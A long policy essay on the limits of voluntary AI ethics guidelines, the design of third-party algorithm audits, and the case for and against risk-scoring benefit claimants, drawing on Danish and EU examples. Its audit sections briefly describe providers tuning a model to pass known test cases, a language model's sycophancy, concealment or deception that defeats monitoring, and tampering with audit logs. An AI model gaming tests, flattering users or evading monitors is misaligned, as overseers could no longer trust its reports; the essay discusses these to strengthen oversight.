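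After industry members objected, the published Guidelines contained neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and Molavi Vasse'i reports that the red lines became "critical concerns". Under the Guidelines, organisations should weigh tensions between principles and document their trade-offs. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text in the world on the subject. In 2021 he still told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right.

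Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the 52 members as industry representatives, including those from lobbying associations, and only four as ethics experts. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DigitalEurope, an association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment. Molavi Vasse'i cites the group's coordinator, Nathalie Smuha, who considered the group very diverse in disciplines and interests.

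Academics, as well as industry, got passages removed. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as machines that develop consciousness. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and it shrank to a footnote. Metzinger's slides show that the group aimed for consensus on its main chapters, and a group that needs consensus gives an effective veto to anyone prepared to hold out. That veto probably explains the loss of the red lines at least as well as the number of company seats does. It also suggests that a group with fewer companies could have produced a rather vague text too.

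Keeping the red lines would not have protected Ana. The document was voluntary, and her agency could have argued that a score for errors in housing claims is nothing like China's scoring of citizens.

The evidence that the Guidelines delayed legislation is mixed. The expert group also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, and Klöver and Fanta report that it stopped discussing laws in November 2018 for fear of finishing the Guidelines late. Work on ethics clearly displaced work on law for several months. However, the Commission wanted the recommendations by June 2019, and the group published them on 26 June. The Commission's white paper on AI followed in February 2020. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, many of the group's members were disappointed with the white paper, partly because they thought it had come too soon.

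### Discrimination that nobody notices

Self-regulation relies on somebody noticing a problem, whether inside the organisation or among the people who complain to it. Discrimination by software can go unnoticed by both groups, and it can happen without anyone intending it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications. The program learned from earlier admission decisions, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so.

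The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, and so tend to live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they do their jobs. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by counting every late report of a change in income as an "error". People with irregular shifts would then get high scores, and staff filling in a questionnaire about bias could honestly answer that they had never used ethnicity or sex.

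The people affected can't easily report a problem either, because they don't know why the system picked them. Zuiderveen Borgesius considers non-discrimination law and data protection law the most relevant legal tools, but notes that most non-discrimination statutes cover only listed characteristics such as skin colour. A model can sort people into groups that match none of these characteristics, such as people who have moved twice in a year, and treating such a group harshly may still deepen social inequality. He thinks additional regulation is probably necessary, and favours considering rules for each sector over one law for all AI.

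He says existing law helps "if effectively enforced", and that condition is a problem for anyone who expects legislation to succeed where guidelines failed. A statute might forbid Ana's agency to flag single parents at more than one and a half times the rate for other claimants, unless it can show that their claims really do contain more errors. The duty would be specific, and a court could impose a penalty. But a single parent who received a letter from the agency could not tell whether it had broken this law. She would need the flagging rates for both groups and the error rates among claimants nobody investigated, which the agency itself may not have. A regulator that waited for complaints would probably receive none. Wagner includes external, independent oversight among his minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, and Mittelstadt asks for independent audits, and a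 statute on welfare software would need both just as much.

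## The case for third-party oversight

A law against unfair flagging does little unless somebody compares the flagging rates. Ana's agency could give that job to its own staff, who know the software and already have the files. A capable internal team might well find the out-of-date register entries. Supporters of third-party oversight doubt that such a team would look hard for problems unwelcome to its managers, or that anyone outside the agency would learn what it found.

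*Outsider Oversight* gives examples from technology companies. Google dismissed researchers from its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved critical to its product plans. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from a consultancy but controlled its scope and how the results reached the public. Internal auditors also tend to start from the concerns of customers and regulators. A company that makes policing software thinks first of the police who use it, although people in the neighbourhoods they patrol may have quite different complaints. Claimants like Ana are in a similar position to those residents.

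Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve this by itself. If the agency picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and can shelve the report, the audit may work no differently from an internal one. The case for third-party oversight therefore depends mostly on how the oversight is designed.

### From choosing a target to checking again

The design in *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, draws on 13 audit schemes from other fields, ranging from confectionery suppliers to nursing homes. An audit that follows its recommendations goes through six steps:

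1. someone chooses a system to examine
2. the auditor gets access to it
3. the auditor tests it against a standard
4. the results become public, at least in summary
5. someone with authority acts on them
6. an auditor returns to see whether the problem has gone

An auditor can't choose to examine a system without knowing it exists, and organisations seldom disclose their use of algorithms. Complaints can help auditors decide where to look. In one analysis, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to report problems with their streets to a city hotline, and benefit claimants may be similarly reluctant to complain. An auditor who relied on complaints could easily spend the year on systems that affect people who are more willing and able to complain. A public list of welfare software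 and routine audits of every system on it would be safer, though more expensive.

Every scheme in the survey gives auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who study AI often have none, and Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising. Partial access can also mislead. An analysis of the accounting firm PwC's factory-style monitoring found that its audits had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Timing matters too, since patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. At Ana's agency, the auditor would have to pick the files, preferably with little warning.

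Without a standard, the auditor and the agency will argue about what counts as a failure. *Outsider Oversight* suggests taking the standard from existing law, for example by asking whether an advertising platform breaches the US Fair Housing Act instead of whether it is biased. At Ana's agency, a duty to verify register entries would serve the same purpose. Auditors can still disagree about how to apply a written standard. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, although a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. But very detailed standards encourage auditors to tick boxes.

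Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system passes or fails a set of published criteria. The auditor can test the system directly or verify evidence from the organisation's own tests. Lam and colleagues, who all worked for an audit firm, base their procedures on verification because it is more efficient and because, they argue, auditors who run their own tests may lack the distance to judge them impartially. Verification makes sense for an organisation with a good internal audit team, but it would probably not have helped Ana, because an agency that never tested its register entries would have had no tests to verify.

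If nobody publishes the results, the agency can withhold them or quote only the flattering parts. Publication need not mean releasing everything. The US body that oversees company auditors withholds its criticisms of an audit firm if the firm fixes the defects within 12 months, and *Outsider Oversight* suggests a register of AI audits with public summaries. A benefits agency could reasonably keep its fraud indicators out of such a summary, but it could publish the share of its repayment demands that proved wrong without helping fraudsters. Evidence on whether publicity changes behaviour is mixed. One study found that food businesses complied better when authorities had to disclose inspection results, while others found similar schemes ineffective.

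The least developed part of the design is what happens after an audit finds a problem. The proposal covers recommendations and disclosure at length, but deliberately leaves open whether its reforms should come through legislation, regulation or self-regulation. An agency that can carry on as before after an audit loses little except staff time. To help Ana, somebody would need the power to suspend repayment demands until the agency had verified the entries behind them.

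Even then, someone has to check again later. Repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it said it would stop. Ana's agency might correct this year's register entries and then join a new register with the same defect.

The evidence comes from fields as different as accounting and car emissions. The paper describes its selection as incomplete and warns that the parts may depend on one another, so that access, for example, might help only if the auditor is independent. Nobody has tested all the parts together on welfare software.

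### Who the outsiders are

The word "outsider" covers bodies with very different powers. The table describes typical arrangements, which vary between countries.

| Outsider | Who pays | What it may demand to see | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as a data protection authority | The state, sometimes through fees | Records and systems within its remit | Often an order to stop; fines where the law allows them against public bodies |
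| Court of audit | The state | Files on how the agency spends and recovers public money | Usually nothing directly, though parliament may act on its report; some can penalise officials |
| Ombudsman | The state | Files relevant to a complaint or inquiry | Usually nothing directly; it recommends remedies |
| Accredited firm | Usually the organisation it audits | Whatever the contract or an audit law provides | It can refuse a certificate, which matters if a law or a buyer requires one |
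| Researchers, journalists and civil society | Universities, readers, donors | Little beyond what any citizen can request | Nothing directly; they can publish and sometimes sue |

*Addressing the regulatory gap* questions whether regulators, which seem the strongest overseers in theory, are independent when they audit state-run systems. The government that sets the regulator's budget may also be counting on the money the audited agency recovers. A court of audit that reports to parliament is more independent of ministers, but it may focus more on whether the agency recovers enough money than on whether the right people are made to pay.

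Researchers and journalists are freer to choose awkward subjects, but they usually depend on access that organisations grant voluntarily, and sometimes they see only documents. The EU AI Act gives them no right to data or models. *Outsider Oversight* proposes certifying a wide range of auditors, including public interest groups, law firms and journalists, because academics may favour new questions over those that matter to the people affected. Certification would help journalists get access, but it would also give whoever controls it the power to take that access away.

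Accredited firms could supply the staff that regulators lack, but it matters who pays them. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool instead of from the firm they were auditing. A benefits system would probably need such a pool too, because there is a serious risk that paying clients will capture their auditors. The pool would have to be independent of the ministry, since a ministry that relies on the system's savings would not be neutral.

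These bodies are more useful together. A journalist might notice that many claimants received the same odd letter, a court of audit could then obtain the files, and a regulator could order the agency to stop.

### What an auditor needs to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its parameters and internal calculations, and retrain it. Grey-box access allows some of this. Outside-the-box access provides information about the system's development and use, including training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results.

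An auditor can learn a lot from queries alone. For example, they could submit Ana's file twice, changing only the number of times she has moved. If her score fell from 0.87 to 0.70, the auditor would know that moving counts against people. However, there are too many possible files to try them all, so what the auditor finds depends on which ones they think of. A provider who knows the test cases in advance can adjust the model to pass them. Casper and colleagues also note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

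Their example of what white-box access adds is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can collect cases in which it panders to conservatives or liberals, but finding none proves little. An auditor who can inspect the model's internal representations could check whether they distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they don't, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to users' politics. An auditor could check in the same way whether Ana's model in effect identifies single parents. If the model is a weighted sum of a dozen inputs, the auditor could start by reading the weights.

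Much of the argument for white-box access concerns deliberate attacks on large neural networks, where seeing the internals helps auditors find inputs that make the system fail. This is less relevant to a welfare risk score, because claimants can't freely choose its inputs. Auditors would probably learn more from the records around the model, including how the provider chose the training files, why the manager set the threshold where it was, and whether anybody checked how old the register entries were.

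Records also let an auditor estimate how many people an error affected. Suppose the auditor draws 50 of the agency's 500 annual repayment demands at random, checks them against leases, and finds that 10 were based on an old register entry. The share among all 500 is then probably between about 11 and 33 per cent, or roughly 55 to 165 people. The auditor could not get this estimate by querying the model, because the model has no information about where people actually live.

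*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Queries produce concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, work for any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Queries may still not be enough on their own, but relying on paperwork is also risky because an agency's documents might describe last year's model. An audit of Ana's agency would need both queries and records.

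Organisations often object that deep access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose precautions drawn from other fields. Auditors can run analyses through an interface that never releases the model, or work in a secure room on the organisation's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks. A benefits agency mainly needs to protect claimants' personal data, and a secure room is well suited to that. The agency can address the provider's trade-secret concerns when it buys the software, by making access for auditors a condition of the contract.

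### Who audits the auditors

An incompetent auditor may be worse than none, because the agency can point to the clean report. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which an authority confirms that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to do a certain kind of check. Every scheme surveyed in *Outsider Oversight* that has organisations choose and pay their own third-party auditors requires accreditation. *Outsider Oversight* favours accreditation over state licensing, which restricts the supply of auditors and has not clearly raised quality in other professions. It also recommends an oversight board modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors. One study found that this body's inspections improved audits by driving weaker audit firms out of the market.

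For AI, the most formal arrangement is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that describes how an organisation should manage its AI. Certification bodies check organisations against it, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for those bodies. A national accreditation service checks the certification bodies. In Britain this is UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems.

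All of these layers concern the management system. Ana's agency could have a named official for AI risk, an annual review and a certificate from an accredited body, and still treat old register entries as facts. Another gap is that ISO/IEC 42006 regulates the certifier's impartiality but doesn't address whether the organisation could have altered the evidence (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*).

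The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of auditors: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that found that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

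A UK government consortium launched in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), and is now doing the groundwork for third-party oversight. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it for an initial year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, among the founding members. The consortium's tasks are to write a code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and map the information they require.

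The code of ethics for auditors will be voluntary, so at first they will work under the kind of voluntary guidance whose weakness led to calls for auditors. The work on auditors' skills and access to information looks more valuable. The UK government acknowledges that firms often withhold information auditors need, but its immediate answer is best-practice guidelines, which would not help an auditor if a benefits agency refused access.

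### Levels of assurance

Two proposals from 2026 detail what an audit report should be able to claim. One of them, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), covers the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a quick look from a thorough investigation. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, and would presumably gain if such audits became normal.

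| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
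| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier companies generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

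Their safeguards for independence are fairly strict. An auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, and no client should provide too much of an audit firm's income (other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent). Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. People who move between companies and audit firms should wait before working on the other side. Auditors should choose their own methods, and if a company refuses access without good reason, they should count the refusal against it. At level 3, the money must come from someone other than the company. Their proposal lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible sources, but recommends none in particular because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

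Level 4 would be of little use to a benefits agency. It is meant to catch a company that secretly trains a dangerous model, and verifying the agency's computer chips would not help Ana. Even the cheapest of these audits would cost more than the €160,000 a year in false debts that her agency raised in the earlier example. Checking 50 files against leases would cost far less and be more likely to find the problem.

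Two other ideas from Brundage and colleagues apply here almost unchanged. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component and readers apply the finding to the whole system. An auditor could truthfully report that Ana's risk model treats single parents and other claimants alike, while the data matching that feeds it still produces false mismatches. They also want audit conclusions to expire. A report would state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, and would lapse when one of them changed. For Ana's agency, retraining the model, joining another register or lowering the threshold should each trigger a new check. An agency would find this inconvenient, but the conditions are easy to add to a report and would stop managers from citing a three-year-old audit of software they have since replaced.

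The safeguards against conflicts of interest need some adapting for government audits. An official who audits a benefits agency is unlikely to have a financial stake in it, but may hope for promotion in the same ministry. A waiting period before the auditor can be promoted there would address that, as would a rule that the ministry can't choose the auditor.

### Grading independence and evidence

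Ghanem and Al-Bander object to describing an auditor as simply independent or not. Their protocol is for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, and it also covers audits in which another AI agent does the checking. It awards three grades from 0 to 3:

- **Control of the auditor.** Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same organisation 1, and a separate organisation that the audited body pays 2. An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3.
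- **Shared technology.** An AI auditor built on the same model and tools as the system it audits gets 0. One that shares no machine-learned component with it gets 3.
- **Evidence.** The system's own account of itself gets 0, and logs that its provider could rewrite get 1. Signed records get 2 if an outside witness would expose any later change. A 3 requires protected hardware that also prevents the provider from inventing records in the first place.

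The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness can spoil an audit. A regulator's auditor who used the audited system's own model and relied on its self-reports would get 0.

The grade for shared technology rests on a simple calculation. Suppose two reviewers each miss a proportion *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The proportion that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

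If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of problems, both miss only 1 per cent when their misses are unrelated, but 10 per cent when their misses are perfectly correlated, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a correlation of about 0.44 from a study in which nine AI judges, built on seven families of models, were worth roughly two independent votes. At that correlation, both reviewers miss 4.9 per cent of problems, so the second catches only about half of what the first missed.

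They apply the protocol to an invented AI agent that checks invoices. An internal team that audits it with the same family of model, using the provider's logs, gets grades of 1, 0 and 1. In their model, this audit finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the missed faults in two categories and none in two others, which include tampering with the logs. An outside firm with different technology and protected records finds at least 77.3 per cent in every category. These figures are calculated from assumed values, such as a 60 per cent chance that an internal team reports what it finds. When they tried other values, the gap persisted but its size changed a good deal.

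In the same model, an internal team with top grades for technology and evidence does better than an audit with a 2 for everything, even though the team's overall grade is only 1. A reader should therefore look at all three grades, not only the overall one.

Ana's agency does not need the full protocol. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a model which scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit, and the grade for shared technology matters mainly if AI does the auditing. The other two grades transfer well to public bodies. The British government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI, for instance, recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team", which could mean a court of audit or a colleague on another team. Grading the tester would show which. Grading the evidence would also help, because if staff at Ana's agency can edit the logs of repayment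 demands, even a court of audit would be working with grade 1 evidence. The agency could improve on that by depositing signed copies of its logs with an outside body as it creates them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a record can be authentic and still mislead, so every important record should state which population it covers, what it leaves out and whether the data collection finished. A sealed log of Ana's case would be authentic and would accurately show that the register listed her brother at her address. An auditor would still have to look at his lease to find out that he had left.

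## The case against scoring benefit claimants at all

Even if an independent auditor examined everything at Ana's agency and the agency fixed every fault the auditor found, it would still rank 40,000 people by how suspicious their circumstances look. Some critics think an agency should not do this however well the model works, and in France campaigners have gone to court over a similar score. Other critics don't object to scoring in principle, but think such software fails so regularly that nobody should use it until its developers show that it works. The first group's best-documented case comes from Denmark.

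### Unusual households in Denmark

Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits authority, pays family benefits and pensions, among other things. It has no employees, so a company called ATP does the work. ATP merges registers of residents' addresses, family ties, homes, incomes and health without asking for their consent. It then runs models on the merged data to list people for investigators to look into. By 2019 the authority had up to 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes four of them, using documents that the authority had partly blacked out.

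One model, Really Single, checks people who receive extra child benefit or pension because they are single. It splits claimants into smaller and smaller groups by inputs such as income, home size and time lived in the area, and picks out those who look least like everyone else. It does not learn from proven cases of fraud. Amnesty International expects it to pick out people who live alone in a large home and people who share a small one with many others. Officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which most people would probably agree is worth checking. But a large household is often just a large family. According to a 2022 study that Amnesty cites, 3 per cent of older people from the Danish majority live in extended families, compared with 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan.

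Model Abroad is used to find people who may have left the country while still claiming benefits. It scores their ties to other countries, with citizenship as one input, and the authority concentrated its search on those with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A third model was trained to detect fictitious jobs in maternity claims, using about 30 known cases, all from one year. The fourth detects unusual patterns of sick leave.

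Udbetaling Danmark denied that discrimination is built into its models. It said that a caseworker reviews every case before any action, that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad, and that citizenship has a low weight. But even a low weight can determine whether someone near the threshold is investigated. If citizenship accounted for 0.03 of Ana's 0.87 score, she would have been investigated only because of her citizenship, since she would otherwise have scored 0.84, below the 0.85 cut-off.

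We do not know how often the models discriminate in practice. According to *How We Did It*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of the investigation, the authority refused a joint audit, saying that the data were too sensitive and that the details would help fraudsters. Amnesty could show that citizenship was an input and that household size might disadvantage some minorities, but without the audit it could not compare how often the models flagged honest people in different groups.

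The one figure the authority released shows that 54 per cent of the Really Single cases its control unit opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. This is a false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong. Amnesty International says that no such model is likely to be completely accurate, but it also responds that the authority must ensure false positives do not occur. Taken literally, that demand would rule out every scoring model and every human investigator.

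Amnesty's formal recommendations are less absolute. They include pausing the system, banning the use of citizenship and proxies for it, and creating an independent authority to oversee the models. But Amnesty also wants Denmark to stop mass processing of residents' data for fraud control, which would leave the Really Single model with almost no data.

### Seven recurring flaws

The computer scientists make a more general argument. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They argue that seven flaws recur and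 that better engineering can't easily remove them. The right-hand column applies each flaw to benefit claims.

| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | In scoring benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make them likelier to reoffend | An investigation can cause arrears or illness even if the score was reasonable |
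| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A health tool looked for the neediest patients by predicting their costs | An "error" may be a late form or a lie |
| The training data don't match the people scored | Some courts use a tool trained on data with over ten times their own rate of violent reoffending | Past files cover only claimants whom somebody chose to investigate |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with 137 | Less serious, since the fact in question already exists |
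| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants high-risk more often | Honest people in some groups may get more letters |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Defendants can't correct the data that COMPAS uses about them | Explaining each score takes staff time |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement | Agencies keep the inputs secret |

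The last two flaws make each other worse, because an explanation detailed enough for an appeal also helps people adapt. Udbetaling Danmark chose secrecy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers and the organisations that use the software should have to justify it, instead of campaigners having to prove harm each time. They judge a system by whether it achieves the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise, and they provide 27 questions to ask those developers. The standard is higher for governments, for decisions that people can't avoid by going elsewhere, and for systems that impose burdens instead of offering opportunities. All three apply to a score that selects benefit claimants for fraud investigations.

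However, none of the eight case studies is a benefits score, and for many combinations of case and flaw the evidence is partial or comes from a similar system. The definition doesn't quite fit either. An investigator can check whether Ana's brother lives with her now, before anybody demands money, but can't check whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. The argument about the limits of prediction is therefore weaker for benefit claims, while the arguments about training data, stand-ins and appeals seem to apply in full. These arguments justify putting the burden of proof on the agency, but they don't show that the agency could never meet it.

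### An audit as a seal of approval

An agency could answer all 27 questions well and still not satisfy someone who thinks it shouldn't be guessing who is in a relationship. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave aside objections to the institution itself, because officials can dismiss them as beyond their control. An auditor may also leave them aside. If the audit measures how often Really Single is right and whether it treats groups alike, a good result lets the authority describe the model as independently audited, and the public may take that as approval of the scoring itself.

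Recommendations to improve accuracy could increase the surveillance that critics object to. An official at Dane Age, an organisation for older people, told Amnesty International that pensioners suspected of living as a couple have to say how much time they spend together and whether they eat together every day. She mentioned electricity and water use as one way to prove that somebody lives alone. A model with access to everyone's meter readings would probably make fewer mistakes than one based on room counts, but it would also expose much more of people's private lives.

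This is a good objection to audits that take a system's purpose for granted, but audits don't have to do that. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate, which an auditor could adopt. But parliament should decide whether the state should infer people's relationships from their floor space, and an auditor's report should at least make clear that the audit has not settled that question.

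People who want to abolish claimant scoring also need audits. Amnesty calls audits a useful tool and cites one that found another Danish algorithm, at the employment ministry, to be discriminatory. Udbetaling Danmark's refusal of a joint audit avoided giving its models an endorsement they might not deserve, but it also kept its critics from finding out whether their objections were right.

Some of what Amnesty found has little to do with scoring. In one case, a municipality wrote to a pensioner who had been married for 46 years, suggesting that he register as separated because his disabled wife had moved into a nursing home. Nothing in his account shows that a model flagged him. Under the authority's guidelines, there are no fixed boundaries between being single and cohabiting, and two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. Abolishing the score would not change those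 guidelines or stop investigators from asking people about their meals.

### What defenders can say

Defenders of scoring first cite the money lost to fraud. *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*, published in September 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts annual federal losses at $233 billion to $521 billion. This wide range covers all federal programmes, including contracts and grants to businesses, so it is weak evidence of how much fraud benefit claimants commit. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a $17 billion programme, has no official estimate of improper payments because the responsible department says it lacks the legal power to demand the necessary information from the states.

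Local figures are smaller and easier to interpret. *Nu klapper fælden* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Danish municipality of Vesthimmerland reviewed 641 cases in 2025, found wrongful payments in 131 and saved almost 11 million kroner. The saving was roughly 80,000 kroner per wrongful case, a substantial sum for a municipality, but about 80 per cent of the cases reviewed involved no wrongful payment. These are the municipality's own figures, and they don't show whether the cases were flagged by a model, a neighbour or an official.

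Better targeting could spare some claimants a review that finds no error. If Vesthimmerland had found errors in 46 per cent of its cases, as the Danish authority did with Really Single, it would have needed only about 285 reviews to find the same 131 errors, and the number of people reviewed without an error being found would have fallen from 510 to 154. The two rates come from different benefits and perhaps different definitions of an error, so this is only what a defender of scoring could hope for. An agency with staff for 800 investigations will also probably carry out 800 however good its model is, so claimants as a whole will face fewer checks only if the agency decides to stop earlier.

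Caseworkers are not neutral either, and Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. In Denmark, investigators also act on anonymous tips from the public, and a neighbour's prejudice is much harder to audit than a model. Removing the score could give tips and hunches more influence. Amsterdam has compared a model with its own caseworkers to try to find out whether that would be worse for minorities.

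The assurance that a caseworker reviews every case is less convincing, because the value of the review depends on how free the caseworker is to disagree with the score. A Danish draft law would make it easier for public bodies to use AI on citizens' data and in casework. Critics say the draft does not explain clearly enough how people will stay in control, according to Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026).

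### Random checks, better forms and underpayments

If the agency can't check everyone, it could draw names at random. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce goods such as college places, with a draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They doubt that lotteries suit decisions like setting bail, where strict equal treatment matters. An investigation is also a burden, but a much smaller one than jail, and a draw gives every claimant the same chance of being investigated.

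Suppose, using invented figures, that 3 per cent of the 40,000 claims at Ana's agency contain an overpayment of €1,600. If the agency checks 800 people at random, it will find about 24 errors and bother 776 honest people. If it checks 800 people picked by a score that is right 46 per cent of the time, it will find 368 errors and bother 432 honest people. Random checks would miss about €550,000 more in overpayments and send 344 more letters to honest people. But nobody would get a letter for having an unusual household. Each claimant would have a 2 per cent chance of being drawn in any year, whereas a score may select the same honest person every year because her circumstances haven't changed.

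A lottery may be more useful on a small scale, alongside the score. If the agency set aside 100 of its 800 checks each year for random claims, it would have 400 after four years. Finding 12 errors among them would suggest that between about 2 and 5 per cent of all claims are wrong. The agency could then work out how much better than chance its score performs and what kinds of error it misses, which it can't learn from files the score selected.

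Preventing errors would make some investigations unnecessary. An official told Amnesty International that the Danish population and building registers contained many mistakes because people have to report changes themselves. Ana's problem began in the same way. If the application form had shown her the names registered at her address and asked whether they were correct, she could have removed her brother before the first payment. GAO also recommends verifying information before paying, although it acknowledges that accepting people's own statements gets money to them faster. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear. Telling claimants when to report a new job might help in a similar way, though it would not prevent deliberate fraud.

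Udbetaling Danmark says its controls are meant to ensure the correct payment of benefits, but all four models that Amnesty describes look for people who receive too much. The agency could use the same registers to find people who receive too little, such as a part-time worker whose hours have fallen and who hasn't realised that her supplement should rise. This would answer part of the charge that the system exists to treat poor people as suspects, though not the objection to merging the registers. It would also cost money instead of saving it, which may be why agencies are slower to do it.

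### What would change minds

Wang and colleagues' presumption can be rebutted. They should accept a benefits score if random checks showed that it finds far more errors than chance, if honest people in every group faced fewer investigations than under caseworkers alone, and if claimants could see and correct the data behind it without eliminating the savings. Someone who objects to the surveillance itself would not be persuaded by any accuracy figure, but might be persuaded by evidence that claimants face more home visits and more investigations based on neighbours' tips once the score is gone.

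Defenders of scoring should change their minds if better forms and random checks recovered nearly as much money, after accounting for staff time and the harm to people wrongly investigated. They should also change their minds if honest members of a minority were investigated much more often under scoring than when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Udbetaling Danmark could not supply the figures for that comparison. According to GIJN, it told Amnesty that it had no demographic data on the people its models classify and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases.

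## Do voluntary commitments change what is deployed?

Defenders of guidelines claim that organisations which adopt them build and run their software differently. Testing this requires comparing the software before and after adoption, which can't be done for Udbetaling Danmark because the records are missing. France comes closer to allowing such a comparison, because its family benefits agency set up an ethics committee in March 2025 and replaced its risk score the following January. Most of the other evidence is about documents and the people who read them.

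### Guidelines, tools and labels

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, began compiling AI ethics guidelines in April 2019. Its *Ethical AI guidelines* (2019) covers the first 83. Twenty-one of them were voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar, and only three of the 21 mentioned any oversight or quality control. A year later the inventory held more than 160 documents, and *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten of them.

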